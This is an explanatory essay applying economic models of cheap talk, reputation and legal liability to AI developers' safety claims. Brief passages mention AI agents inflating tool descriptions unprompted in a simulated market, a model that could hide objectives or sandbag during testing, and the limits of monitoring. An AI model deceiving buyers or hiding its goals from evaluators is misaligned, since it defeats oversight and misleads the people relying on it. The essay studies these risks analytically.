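# Reputation and Legal Liability as Ways of Enforcing Truthful Disclosure

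## What are the two ways of making a false statement costly?

A company usually knows more about its product than the people deciding whether to use it, and it can tell them false things that they often cannot check. Reputation and legal liability may still keep it truthful. People who find out that a company misled them buy less from it, lend it less and believe less of what it tells them next. The business or influence it loses is the reputational penalty. Under legal liability, a court may also make it pay damages or a fine, or order it to change what it does. Economists study reputation mostly with the theory of repeated games, which covers parties who deal with one another again and again. Liability belongs to law and economics, the study of how legal rules change people's incentives.

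AI developers make claims of this kind with every major release. On 9 June 2026 the US company Anthropic launched the language model Claude Fable 5. Its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), described the model as one the company had "made safe for general use". Anthropic wrote that without safeguards, people could misuse the model's abilities in areas like cybersecurity to do serious damage, so queries on some topics would go to an older model.

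A bank considering Fable 5, or an official deciding whether to object, could read Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a technical report of more than 300 pages on how the company tested the model. Outside groups, such as the evaluator METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, contributed tests. But few readers could repeat any of this work, and Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house, at least for the next version, Fable 5.1, according to that model's *System Card* (2026). The bank therefore mostly had to trust Anthropic, which would earn money if the bank used the model.

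Theorists call the party that knows the facts and reports on them the sender, and the party that acts on the report the receiver.

### Why a one-off assurance carries no information

Cheap talk is a statement that costs nothing to make and carries no penalty in itself if it is false. It can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, describe a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer, Rayco, that does not. If Sally would enjoy a demanding job with high ability but be miserable in it with low ability, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can believe her. But if the demanding job pays more and Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, and Rayco learns nothing from the claim.

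Sobel (2007) states in *Cheap Talk* that cheap talk can be informative only if senders who know different things want different responses from the receiver. He adds that this rules out informative cheap talk about quality, because the seller of a bad product wants the sale as much as the seller of a good one.

The numerical example below applies to both penalties. It adapts one from *Persuasion for the Long-Run* (Best and Quigley, 2016), where a construction firm seeks a mayor's permission for a project whose quality only the firm knows. Here the sender is a developer with a product to release.

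- Each period the developer has a new release, which is safe with probability 1/3. The developer learns whether it is safe. The receiver does not.
- The developer reports "safe" or "unsafe", and the receiver accepts or refuses.
- The receiver gains 1 by accepting a safe release, loses 1 by accepting an unsafe one and gets 0 by refusing. It therefore accepts only if it thinks safety at least 50% likely.
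- The developer earns 1 whenever the receiver accepts, whether or not the release is safe, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the developer and the receiver meet only once. Without a report, the receiver refuses, because accepting would give it an average loss of 1/3. If it instead trusted the developer and accepted whenever it heard "safe", a developer with an unsafe release would earn 1 by reporting "safe" and 0 by telling the truth, so it would report "safe". A developer with a safe release would do the same. The report would therefore leave the chance of safety at 1/3, and the receiver would refuse.

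The developer has no reason to limit its lying to a level the receiver would tolerate. If it reports a fraction *x* of its unsafe releases as safe, a release reported "safe" really is safe with probability 1/(1 + 2*x*). That is at least 50%, high enough for the receiver to accept, as long as *x* is no more than one half. But as long as "safe" wins acceptance more often than "unsafe" does, the developer gains by lying about every unsafe release. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour alone, both reports must therefore meet the same response. That response must be refusal, because safety is only 1/3 likely overall and so cannot be 50% likely after every possible report. Game theorists call this outcome babbling, because the reports carry no information and the receiver ignores them.

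Babbling is bad for both parties, as the average payoffs per release show.

| How the developer reports | What the receiver does | Developer earns | Receiver earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbling | Always refuses | 0 | 0 |
| Truthfully | Accepts when told "safe" | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| "Safe" for all safe releases and half the unsafe ones | Accepts when told "safe" | 2/3 | 0 |

The developer would like the last row best, but it could reach that row in a single meeting only by committing in advance to a fixed rate of lying. Even the middle row, which both sides prefer to babbling, is out of reach because the developer gains exactly 1 from each successful lie. If each lie also carried an average penalty of more than 1, the developer would report truthfully and the receiver could believe it. The developer would then be better off, so a sender can have reason to welcome a penalty for its own lies.

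The example assumes that the developer does not care whether an accepted release does harm, but a real developer would usually suffer some of the damage itself. If an unsafe release harmed the developer by more than the 1 it gained from acceptance, its interests would match the receiver's, and the receiver could believe it without any penalty for lying, as with the first Sally. Farrell and Rabin also cover the intermediate case, where a sender who wants to exaggerate only a little can still convey something, though imprecisely. It is debatable how far this makes safety claims credible, because most of the harm in a large accident falls on other people, and a developer that looks only to its own interest will weigh its share of the harm against a gain that it keeps in full.

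People also lie less than the theory predicts, as Farrell and Rabin themselves remark. *Toolflation* (2026) found something similar in a simulated market where AI agents sold software tools. Descriptions were free to write, and buyers could not check them. Every seller model inflated its claims without being told to, yet in sixteen of the twenty markets the inflation stayed mild. Where it became severe, the market came close to babbling. Buyers chose by position in the list, the most capable tool got less than a fifth of the choices, and tools that answered almost nothing got between a quarter and two fifths. The incentive to inflate was the same in all twenty markets, so in the mild ones only the sellers' own restraint protected buyers.

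### What the buyer can find out

A seller is penalized for a lie only if someone discovers it, and how easily a buyer can do so depends on the product. Buyers can judge what economists call a search good before paying, as when they try on a coat. They can judge an experience good, such as a restaurant meal, only by consuming it. With a credence good, they cannot tell even afterwards whether it was what they needed. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods to an earlier classification by the economist Phillip Nelson.

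Car repair is the standard example. The customer can see that the car runs again, but not whether the mechanic replaced the engine when an adjustment would have been enough. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) collects some evidence that experts exploit this. A US Department of Transportation survey estimated that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. A Swiss study found that the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. The Swiss comparison is only suggestive, since doctors' families may differ in health or in their willingness to have surgery.

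Theorists disagree about whether competition can eliminate fraud in such markets. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model it can if customers are alike, the expert who diagnoses the problem also treats it, and either the customer can verify which treatment he received or the law makes the expert liable for a treatment that fails. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, find that no fraud-free equilibrium exists when customers differ in patience and search costs and the supplier cannot observe these differences. Their assumption about customers seems closer to most real markets, which is a reason to doubt that competition alone will produce honesty.

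An AI model is partly an experience good, since a user soon notices if it writes bad code. But when the claim is that the model will not help cause a disaster, it is much closer to a credence good.

### Who punishes, and what has to be in place

Neither penalty works unless someone learns that the statement was false. The revelation probability, *q*, is the chance that the audience learns that a given false statement is false. Outside evaluators can raise *q*, and AI developers have been giving them more work, but Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about their science and independence. Staff, who are also an audience for their employer's claims, are better placed to spot false ones and know far more than customers do. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*,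 her account of the worries inside the two companies.

Whoever learns the truth must also be able to punish the sender, or tell someone who can. With reputation, the people who can punish are those the sender wants to deal with. Customers can go elsewhere, investors can ask for better terms, employees can quit and partners can end a contract, all without anyone's permission. But they have to hear the truth first, and *Reputation Failure* (Arbel, 2019) explains why they often don't. A customer who reports a bad experience goes to the trouble of doing so mainly for the benefit of strangers, so people share too little of what they know, and share it late.

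Under liability, courts and regulators punish the sender, and they can take far more from him than one angry customer can. But a court needs proof, so some lies that everyone has seen through carry no legal penalty. Dulleck and Kerschbamer separate what a customer can observe from what he can verify, meaning prove to a court. A patient may be sure that a treatment did nothing for him but be unable to prove it. Customers can leave on suspicion alone, so they sometimes leave a sender who told the truth. If *p* is the conviction probability, meaning the chance that a false statement leads to a legal penalty, and *F* is the size of that penalty, the sender's expected legal cost of lying is *p* times *F*.

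A punishment deters false statements only if the sender still has something to lose when it arrives. A fine does little to deter a company with no assets, and losing future business does little to deter one that is about to close or cares mainly about this year. The discount factor, δ, measures how much future losses matter to the sender. It is the value today of one unit of profit next period, and it lies between 0 and 1. A sender with a δ of 0.9 treats a loss of 10 next period as a loss of 9 now, while one with a δ of 0.2 treats it as a loss of 2. Arbel quotes Adam Smith's description of someone for whom reputation works well, a trader who makes perhaps twenty contracts in a day and would lose more by looking like a cheat than he could gain by cheating. A developer with a few major releases a year is not in that position, although each release matters far more to it than one contract did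 to Smith's trader. Whether wanting to be believed at the next release is enough to keep the developer truthful depends on δ and on what future acceptance is worth.

### Conduct claims and risk claims

The example treats "safe" as simply true or false, but real safety claims come in two kinds. A conduct claim is about what the sender did or found, such as which tests it ran and what the results were. A risk claim is about how likely future harm is. It is much easier to catch a lie in a conduct claim than in a risk claim.

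On 25 June 2026, Anthropic corrected one checkable statement and one judgment in the Fable 5 system card. The card had described a change in the grading of one capability test, BenchCAD, that was not yet part of the runs behind the published scores. Anyone with the records of those runs could have found the mistake. Anthropic also changed the card's summary of alignment risk, the risk that the model itself acts against its makers' intentions, from "low" to "very low" to match a later section. No record of a test run could settle which wording was right. By September, in the card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic put the risk of catastrophic harm from this source at "low rather than very low", citing its increased uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. That change does not make the June wording a lie or even an error, because the estimate could have been reasonable on the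 evidence available in June.

Events also rarely show whether a published risk estimate was accurate. A year without a disaster is almost certain if the true annual chance is 1 in 1,000, and still 95% likely if it is 1 in 20, so such a year is very weak evidence about which figure was right. A developer that privately believed 1 in 20 and published "very low" would probably look vindicated. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) consists largely of numbered claims worded like "very low", including that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely".

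Readers with the same test results can also disagree in good faith about the risk. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is a commentary on the system card that Anthropic published in November. Mowshowitz accepted the company's judgement that the new model fell short of its higher threshold for biological weapons, and tentatively accepted that misalignment risk was low. But he rejected the decision that the model had not crossed a threshold for speeding up AI research, citing METR's estimate that such research inside Anthropic was already going about 1.9 times as fast. To punish a false risk claim, someone would therefore have to show that the sender did not believe it, which usually takes internal documents or a witness.

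Some statements fall between the two. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that tests of a model's behaviour can show that it has a given capability but not that it has no hidden objective, because a model that hides one during testing leaves the same record as a model without one. Test records can therefore support the conduct claim "We tested for hidden objectives and found none", but not the claim "The model has no hidden objectives". In the September card, Anthropic wrote that its monitoring "did not find any instances of sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming on tests), which could be true even of a model that sandbags well enough to avoid detection.

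## When does the wish to be believed later make an advisor tell the truth?

A developer that wants people to believe it about today's release will also want them to believe it about the next one. To see when this wish keeps the developer truthful, suppose the example of the developer and the receiver repeats with no fixed end. Each period brings a new release, safe with probability 1/3 whatever came before, and a new receiver who decides once. After the decision everyone learns whether the release was safe, and later receivers know the developer's whole record. These assumptions are generous, since in practice people may learn the truth late or never. Best and Quigley study the same game with their construction firm and a succession of mayors.

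### How patient the developer has to be

Suppose receivers believe the developer until it reports an unsafe release as safe, and then ignore all its later reports. The developer earns nothing once they ignore it.

Now take a developer that has just learned that its release is unsafe. If it lies, it earns 1 today and nothing from then on. If it tells the truth, it earns nothing today, but receivers go on believing it. One later release in three will be safe, so it can expect 1/3 per period from the next period onwards. Today that stream is worth

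δ/3 + δ²/3 + δ³/3 + … = δ / (3(1 − δ)).

Telling the truth is at least as good as lying when this sum is 1 or more. That means δ ≥ 3(1 − δ), so δ must be at least 3/4. A developer with a safe release has no reason to call it unsafe, and receivers are better off accepting a truthful developer's report of "safe", so neither side gains by departing from the arrangement.

The sum is the reputational penalty, in the same units as the gain from the lie. A penalty of 1 is needed to deter a lie. The penalty is 3 when δ is 0.9 but only 1/3 when δ is 0.5. Receivers can deter a lie without ignoring the developer forever. When δ is 0.9, ignoring it for four releases produces a penalty of 1.03, which is just enough, while ignoring it for three produces only 0.81.

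δ depends on both how much a developer discounts profits from its next release and the chance that there is no next release. If a developer discounts its profits by 10% a year and is certain to release again, δ falls below the 3/4 threshold only if its releases are more than about 2.7 years apart. But if it releases once a year and has a one in four chance of going bankrupt or leaving the market before the next release, its effective δ is 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, so it does better by lying.

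The threshold also depends on the share μ of the developer's releases that are safe. Honesty requires a δ of at least 1/(1 + μ), which is about 0.91 if one release in ten is safe. Developers with the worst products, who have the most occasions to lie, therefore lose the least if they are no longer believed.

The threat to ignore the developer's reports does not deter lying when the receiver would accept releases without them. If 60% of releases were safe, a receiver who ignored the reports would accept everything, and the developer would earn 1 every time, more than the 0.6 it could earn by telling the truth. Best and Quigley prove more generally that a patient sender can sustain truth-telling in this way only if its payoff from telling the truth is higher than its payoff in the worst equilibrium of a single meeting. This kind of reputation therefore gives little protection against a seller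 whose customers would buy even if they ignored its claims.

### Why occasional lying earns nothing extra

Best and Quigley show that a patient developer can't do better than honesty by settling into the highest rate of lying that receivers tolerate, even when every lie is discovered. That rate is half of its unsafe releases, and sustaining it would earn the developer 2/3 per release instead of 1/3.

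The argument starts with a developer that lies about only some of its unsafe releases. Such a developer must be indifferent each time between lying and telling the truth, because if lying were better it would lie about all of them. A lie earns 1 more today, so it must reduce later earnings by exactly 1. Now suppose that, by luck, this developer tells the truth every time. Because it was indifferent at every step, its earnings along this path equal the value of its lying strategy. But a developer that never gets an unsafe release accepted earns at most 1/3 per release, so the lying strategy is also worth at most 1/3.

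Some equilibria involve lying, and they are wasteful. In one that Best and Quigley describe, the developer lies about half its unsafe releases in normal times, and receivers accept whatever it calls safe. When a lie comes out, receivers ignore the developer for just long enough to cancel its gain from the lie. With a δ of 0.9, they ignore it for a little under four releases on average. A lie comes out in one normal period out of three, so receivers trust the developer for about three releases before each spell of distrust.

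Receivers gain nothing in either phase. In normal times the lies cancel the benefit of the safe releases, and during the spells receivers turn away safe releases along with unsafe ones. The developer earns the same 1/3 as an honest developer would. Best and Quigley, writing just after the Brexit referendum and the 2016 US presidential election, tentatively suggested that voters' disregard for experts was a spell of this kind, though voters may have had other reasons.

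A δ of 3/4 or more therefore makes honesty possible but not certain. The cycle of trust and distrust is also an equilibrium for the same patient developer, and it gives the developer the same payoff as honesty. Babbling at every release is an equilibrium too. The theory does not determine which equilibrium a real developer and its public will end up in.

### Lies that outsiders can audit

Occasional lying fails because receivers who discover a false report cannot tell whether the developer was lying at the tolerated rate or more often, so they have to punish it either way. Best and Quigley solve this problem with a coin and a cup. Before learning whether its release is safe, the developer shakes a coin under a cup, looks at it and leaves it there. It then follows a fixed rule of reporting "unsafe" only if the release is unsafe and the coin shows tails. The receiver decides without seeing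 the coin, then lifts the cup to check whether a false report followed the rule.

A report of "safe" still means a 50% chance of safety, so the receiver accepts. Afterwards anyone can check the coin and the release against the rule. The rule allows a false report when the coin lands heads, so only a false report after tails ends the developer's credibility. The developer now earns the full 2/3. Because it has more future income to protect than an honest developer, it needs less patience, and it keeps to the rule as long as δ is at least 3/5.

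Cryptographers use something similar, called a commitment scheme, which lets a person fix a value now and reveal it later without being able to change it. Pei (2020), in *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost*, objects that the coin device tacitly assumes commitment, because the sender would have to disclose the coin truthfully when that is against its interest. The objection applies to any arrangement in which the developer keeps the record of its own coin tosses, but not to a literal cup, which the receiver lifts.

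Best and Quigley's other device is a mediator who passes advice from the sender to receivers. Over a long stretch, the mediator compares the sender's reports with what later comes out. If the record would be very unlikely for a truthful sender, the mediator stops passing on useful advice for a long while. This works even when feedback on each report is noisy, because errors average out over the stretch. An impatient sender tends to put its few lies near the beginning, so the mediator must also hide from receivers how far along the stretch they are. Otherwise, the early ones would stop listening. The nearest real example is eBay, which sorted sellers into bands by their feedback over fixed windows of sales.

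In the final version of the paper, a public record of coarse summary statistics has the same effect. Best and Quigley find that when the record shows everything, persuasion often requires punishment that lowers the sender's payoff, even if receivers can check accuracy perfectly. A record of summaries lets the sender sustain, without that loss, any pattern of communication it prefers to one-off cheap talk.

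A sender that makes many claims at once may need no device. If a broker advises hundreds of clients on the same day, the clients can together compare the share of false recommendations with the share they expected. The larger the group, the lower the risk that it punishes the broker for bad luck.

These arrangements mostly help the sender. Receivers get 0 per release with the coin and cup, the same as in the cycle of trust and distrust, whereas honesty would have given them 1/3. A better record makes a sender more credible, but it can do so by letting the sender keep lying at a steady rate.

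### When receivers don't know what kind of sender they face

All of this assumes that receivers know the developer cares only about acceptance. Usually they think it might be scrupulous, which changes what reputation can do.

Suppose only three releases remain and receivers are sure that the developer is an opportunist. Concern for its record then gives it no reason to tell the truth. It will lie about the last release if it can, so receivers will ignore that report whatever its record. The developer therefore has no reputation to protect at the second release, and so none at the first. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, let receivers be unsure of the sender's motives and found that a sender can then benefit from building trust with accurate and valuable information and later exploiting it. Morris (2001) explains in *Political Correctness* that the bad adviser in this work has interests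 opposed to the receiver's. The developer in the example is merely indifferent to the receiver's interests, but it behaves in much the same way.

Suppose δ is 0.9 and receivers think the developer is at least 50% likely to be an honest type that always reports the truth.

- At the last release, an opportunist reports "safe" whatever it knows. Receivers accept, since at these odds the report is right at least half the time.
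- At the second, an opportunist with an unsafe release lies. That earns it 1 now, whereas admitting the truth would earn it only the last release, worth 0.9 today.
- At the first, an opportunist with an unsafe release admits it. The second release will then bring it 1 for certain, and if that release happens to be safe, its record stays clean and it can have the last one too. Together these are worth 0.9 × 1.3, or 1.17, which beats the 1 it could get by lying at once.

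The opportunist therefore tells the truth at the first release and lies at the next opportunity. Its first report is truthful because receivers are unsure whether it is an opportunist. If they were certain it was, the report would be babbling. Until the opportunist lies, receivers cannot tell its record from that of a developer that would never lie, and it needs that spotless record for the lie to be believed.

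Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022), in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, used proofs and computation to study a sender's reputation over infinitely many periods. Receivers think the sender may be a type that always reports the good state truthfully and misreports the bad one at some fixed, tolerable rate. The sender's reputation is the probability they assign to this type. In the equilibrium that is best for a rational sender, it mixes truth and lies at most levels of reputation and, with rare exceptions, lies more often as its reputation improves. When its reputation is very high, it lies about every bad state and receivers still believe it. As anecdotal parallels, Mathevet and colleagues cite Toyota's safety recalls and Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions, where the firms relaxed their standards at a peak of popularity.

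A very patient sender does much better when receivers are unsure of its motives than when they know them. In the running example, its payoff is at most 1/3 if receivers know its motives. If they are unsure, its payoff approaches 2/3 as δ approaches 1, provided the mechanical type lies at close to the highest rate that receivers will tolerate. The sender can exceed 1/3 because a lie lowers its reputation and therefore its future payoff, so it loses by lying without receivers having to stop listening.

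For any given δ, however, Mathevet and colleagues find that if the mechanical type lies at a rate too close to the highest tolerable one, the rational sender earns no more than it would with no reputation to build, unless its reputation is already extremely high.

### Lies that look like mistakes

In these models an honest sender is never wrong by accident, so one exposed lie is strong evidence of dishonesty. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extended Sobel's work to senders whose information is unreliable, such as insiders and financial gurus who make announcements that move prices. It found that opportunists can manipulate a market repeatedly without the public ever fully finding them out.

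For example, suppose that a developer's own tests miss one unsafe release in ten. An honest developer then calls 10% of its unsafe releases safe. If an opportunist also lies about half of the unsafe releases its tests catch, it calls 55% of all its unsafe releases safe. Receivers who are 90% sure that the developer is honest, and then see a "safe" release turn out unsafe, should lower their confidence to about 62%. They should still accept the next release it calls safe, because the report would be right about 65% of the time. If the developer then admits that two releases are unsafe, their confidence rises to about 87%. If the tests had been perfect, the first false report would have permanently exposed the opportunist.

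Honest developers suffer from this too, since they lose the same trust when they make mistakes. Receivers who ignored a developer forever after one false report would eventually ignore every honest developer. Benabou and Laroque concluded that where truthfulness is hard to verify, restrictions on trading by insiders may be needed to keep prices informative. Such restrictions reduce the temptation to mislead where reputation is not enough to prevent it.

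### How much doubt is worth

The argument of Mathevet and colleagues requires receivers to believe that some senders lie at a fixed rate regardless of their payoff. *Repeated communication with private lying costs* (Pei 2023), the published version of the 2020 draft, does not assume such senders. Senders in its basic model differ only in how much lying bothers them. This discomfort lowers a sender's payoff by *c* for each false report, and only the sender knows its own *c*. Because *c* is less than the 1 that a sender gains from acceptance, every sender would lie about an unsafe release if receivers believed the report.

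If receivers knew *c*, the sender could earn no more than honesty pays, however patient it was. When they don't, the most that a very patient sender can earn per release is

μ × [1 + (C − c) / (2μ + C(1 − 2μ))],

where μ is the share of safe releases, as before, and C is the highest lying cost that receivers think possible. Let μ be 1/3 and C be 0.5, and take a developer with no scruples at all, so that *c* is 0. The fraction is 0.5 divided by 5/6, which is 0.6, and the payoff is 1/3 × 1.6, or about 0.53. An honest developer would earn 0.33.

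The developer's average payoff of 0.53 comes from the periods in which receivers trust it. These make up four-fifths of all periods, with early ones counting for more. In them the developer reports half of its unsafe releases as safe and earns 2/3 on average, and four-fifths of 2/3 is 0.53. In the remaining fifth, receivers refuse every release, whatever the developer reports. Receivers gain nothing on average over all periods, so compared with full honesty they lose 0.33 per release and the developer gains 0.2. The difference is the value of the safe releases that receivers refuse in the periods of distrust.

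The unscrupulous developer profits from the possibility that it is a more scrupulous type. It earns only 0.38 if the highest lying cost receivers consider possible is 0.1, and 0.64 if that cost is 0.9. In the limit, the probability that receivers assign to the most scrupulous type makes no difference, because a patient enough developer can take the time to build a reputation for resembling that type, even if receivers think it very unlikely. The most scrupulous type itself earns just 1/3 after its lying costs, since it has no more trustworthy type to imitate.

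It is surprising that this profit can last, because an unscrupulous developer can earn it only by behaving worse than a scrupulous one, which reveals its type. Pei constructs an equilibrium in which receivers learn the type very slowly. For a long time they trust the developer, and both types mix truth and lies, though the unscrupulous one lies more. Its reputation rises a little each time it admits that a release is unsafe and falls each time it lies, so it can regain through admissions the reputation it loses by lying.

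This phase ends when the developer's reputation gets so high that one more admission would convince receivers completely, or when the developer has lied so often that receivers no longer always trust it. In the first case, the unscrupulous type is certain to lie, so a developer that makes the admission shows that it is scrupulous.

The possibility of an incorruptible developer can reduce these profits. In a version where the developer can make recommendations but cannot talk about itself, Pei supposes that receivers think it might be unwilling ever to lie. Somewhat less scrupulous developers can then get the full payoff from honesty by imitating the incorruptible one. They therefore lie less, which makes it harder for unscrupulous developers to blend in with them. If the developer can declare at the outset whether it is ethical, this effect disappears in some equilibria.

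Pei calls the main result "a proof of concept rather than a general lesson", which seems right, since it depends on a very patient sender, two possible states and an equilibrium that suits the sender. Even so, the result means that receivers' continued trust in a developer with a mixed record does not show that they benefit from trusting it.

### Whether distrust survives an apology

The developer's honesty at a δ of 3/4 depends on the threat that receivers will ignore a liar for ever. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2026), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, doubt that anyone would carry out this threat. They compare it to the proverb "Fool me once, shame on you", and to a parent who says such things to a child without meaning them. After a lie, both sides earn 0 per release while the distrust lasts, but both would earn 1/3 if they agreed to start afresh. Since the two sides can talk, they probably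 will agree to this, and a developer that expects them to has little to fear from lying.

Kivinen and Kuzmics therefore look for arrangements in which the two sides never both prefer to switch to another phase of the same arrangement. This requires the punishing side to do at least as well while punishing as in normal times.

Full honesty fails this test because it already gives the receiver the best payoff available. The only punishment that doesn't lower that payoff is to keep believing the developer and acting on its reports, which the developer can exploit by lying. Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that the receiver's payoff must stay below the full-honesty payoff by some fixed margin, no matter how patient the two sides are. The proof assumes only that the receiver has a different best action for each state of the world and that the developer would sometimes prefer a different action.

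The best a receiver can do is a compromise. In the running example, their conditions allow a patient receiver to get almost 1/6 per release, half of what full honesty would give, while the developer gets slightly more than 1/2. The developer reports truthfully. The receiver accepts every release the developer calls safe and, to reward honesty, slightly more than a quarter of those the developer admits are unsafe. If the developer lies, the receiver punishes it for a time by accepting only about half of the releases it calls safe and none of the others. The receiver still gets its 1/6 during the punishment, so it has no reason to stop early, and the developer cannot get more than 1/2 whatever it reports.

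The same result can come about less openly, when the developer misrepresents about a quarter of its unsafe releases and the receiver pretends to believe it.

This is a serious problem for the threat of lasting distrust, but I expect it matters more in some relationships than in others.

Kivinen and Kuzmics have in mind a politician who cannot dismiss a long-serving official and has no other source of information, as in the television comedy *Yes Minister*. A government agency that depends on one supplier is in a similar position. The comparison does not fit a developer with thousands of separate customers, because there is no single party for the developer to reconcile with.

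Renegotiation also matters less when a lie changes what receivers think of the sender. In Kivinen and Kuzmics's model, the two sides know each other's motives from the start, so a lie reveals nothing new about the liar and they can fully restore the relationship by agreeing to start afresh. If a lie instead convinces receivers that the sender is an opportunist, they will doubt its next report even if they want to reconcile.

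*A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) studies a reputation of this sort, but the firm in it earns its reputation by keeping promises, while the other models are about reporting facts. The firm announces what it will do and then does it or doesn't. It is either an honest type, which chooses its announcements strategically but always keeps its word, or an opportunist. Customers can see whether it has kept its word before.

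In one example, high quality is worth producing only when the firm's costs are low, say 60% of the time. A firm that promised high quality in just those periods, and whose customers believed it, would earn 0.6 on average. Without announcements, a firm with a reputation for always producing high quality can end up earning only 0.2, because it has to deliver even when its costs are high. A firm with a reputation for honesty could in principle earn the full 0.6, because it can promise high quality only when its costs are low.

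But the firm may not get it. If customers suspect that anyone who promises high quality is an opportunist, even the honest type does better to promise low quality, so customers never learn whether their suspicion is right. Both types then earn nothing. Fudenberg and colleagues find that a little uncertainty about what the firm is able to do prevents this outcome. Suppose that in 1% of periods it can produce only high quality and in another 1% only low quality. An honest firm must now sometimes promise high quality, so customers cannot treat the promise as proof of bad faith. Each time they disbelieve the firm and it keeps its word, they gain evidence that it is honest, and this can happen only a limited number of times before they believe it. A patient firm then earns at least about 0.57 in every equilibrium, whichever type it is.

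Their guarantee covers every equilibrium, which is much stronger than the finding that honesty is *possible* when δ is at least 3/4. It extends to a seller that chooses its effort, observes the quality of its product and then reports on that quality, provided effort does not completely determine quality. This case is closer to that of a developer reporting on a release. But the guarantee covers only the seller's payoff, for the opportunist as well as the honest type. It also requires customers to see evidence, period after period, of whether the seller's announcements were true.

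## When does concern for reputation make reports less informative?

The liars in these models all gain from the lie itself. But an adviser who wants exactly what the receiver wants may also say something false, just to protect its reputation.

### The honest adviser and the suspicious answer

Morris mentions a foreign policy analyst during the Cold War who favoured better relations with Cuba but was not soft on communism. Anyone who heard the analyst recommend this would have suspected the analyst of being soft and discounted their advice on other questions. An analyst who cared enough about those other questions might have advised against better relations.

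In one reading of Morris's model, a public official takes advice from an expert who may secretly favour an industry. A product is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and the expert has evidence that points the right way three times in four. The official chooses how freely to allow the product, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best choice equals the probability that it is safe. An honest expert wants the official to choose well, while a biased one wants the product allowed as freely as possible. Afterwards everyone learns whether the product was safe, and the official asks the same expert about a second and final product.

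When reporting on the second product, neither type of expert has a reputation left to protect, so the honest one reports what she found and the biased one says "safe" whatever she found. How much a "safe" report changes the official's mind therefore depends on how much he trusts her. Suppose that, at the first product, he thinks she is 50% likely to be honest and that a biased expert always says "safe".

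| First report | What the product turns out to be | Official's trust afterwards | Chance of safety he would infer from a second "safe" report |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe" | Either | 100% | 75% |
| "Safe" | Safe | 43% | 57% |
| "Safe" | Unsafe | 20% | 53% |

An expert who says "safe" loses trust even when she is right. If the product is safe, a biased expert is certain to have said so, while an honest one had only a 75% chance of finding evidence for it. A correct report of "safe" is therefore slight evidence of bias.

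Suppose an honest expert's evidence points to "safe", so that the right estimate is 75%. If she says "safe", the official's estimate is 58%. If she says "unsafe", it falls to 25%, because only honest experts say that. Morris measures the official's loss by the square of his error, so lying adds about 0.22 (0.5² − 0.167²) to his loss on the first product. In return, the official will trust her fully next time, which is worth about 0.019 if the second decision matters as much as the first. She therefore tells the truth unless the second decision matters more than about 12 times as much as the first.

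Beyond that point the official learns nothing from the reports. If the honest expert called some apparently safe products unsafe, a larger share of "safe" reports would come from biased experts. A "safe" report would then influence the official less and damage the expert's reputation more, so she would have even less reason to give one, and in this example the reports end up as babbling. Morris proves that the same happens in general once later decisions matter enough compared with the present one. A longer relationship does not reliably help, because he shows that informative advice can be impossible even when the honest adviser is extremely patient and the biased one is extremely impatient.

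The official can still benefit from considering the expert's record. Doing so may sometimes lead a biased expert to give an honest "unsafe" report, and it helps the official learn whom to trust. Morris finds that the net effect can be positive or negative, but that it is positive when the present decision matters more than the later one.

The result also depends on the official suspecting bias in only one direction. If he thinks the expert could equally be an alarmist, the honest expert can report truthfully in this two-answer model. In Sobel's work and in Benabou and Laroque's, the bad adviser wants the receiver to choose wrongly, so telling the truth never looks suspicious.

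Truth-telling becomes possible again if the expert's evidence is perfect and she cares enough about the later decision, because a wrong report must then be a lie. Most importantly, it becomes possible if she can prove afterwards what evidence she had. The problem arises with what Morris calls "soft" information, such as an expert's overall judgement. An evaluator's opinion that a model is acceptably safe is soft information.

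### Experts who want to look well informed

An expert with no stake in the decision may still misreport because she wants people to think she knows her subject. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) study experts whose audience judges them by comparing each report with what later happens.

In the simplest case, there are two possible states and two possible findings. An expert who is right 75% of the time reports truthfully only if the audience initially thinks each state is between 25% and 75% likely. In the running example, one release in three is safe, so she can report truthfully.

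But suppose that nine releases in ten are safe, and she finds signs of danger in one. That release is still 75% likely to be safe, so she reports "safe" because that is more likely to prove right. The audience knows that she would say "safe" whatever she found, so it ignores her report. Its estimate of the danger stays at 10%, though her finding would have raised it to 25%. The problem is worse for rare disasters. The same finding would raise a risk of 1 in 1,000 to only about 3 in 1,000, so an expert who gave a warning every time she found such signs would look wrong in about 997 cases out of 1,000.

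*Professional advice* (2006), by the same two economists, finds that an expert cannot avoid this by reporting how strong her evidence is, because such reports would not be credible. If the audience took them at face value, she would shift her report towards whatever would make her look best on average. For a moderately uncertain audience, that means a more moderate report than her evidence supports. In the model, she can credibly send at most two different messages, so she can convey which way her evidence points but not how strongly.

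Sometimes she can't convey even that. Consider a case with two possible states, where the expert's strongest evidence would be right 75% of the time if both were equally likely. She is credible only if the audience initially gives each state a probability between about 49% and 51%. No expert, however good, is credible if the audience initially gives either state a probability below a third.

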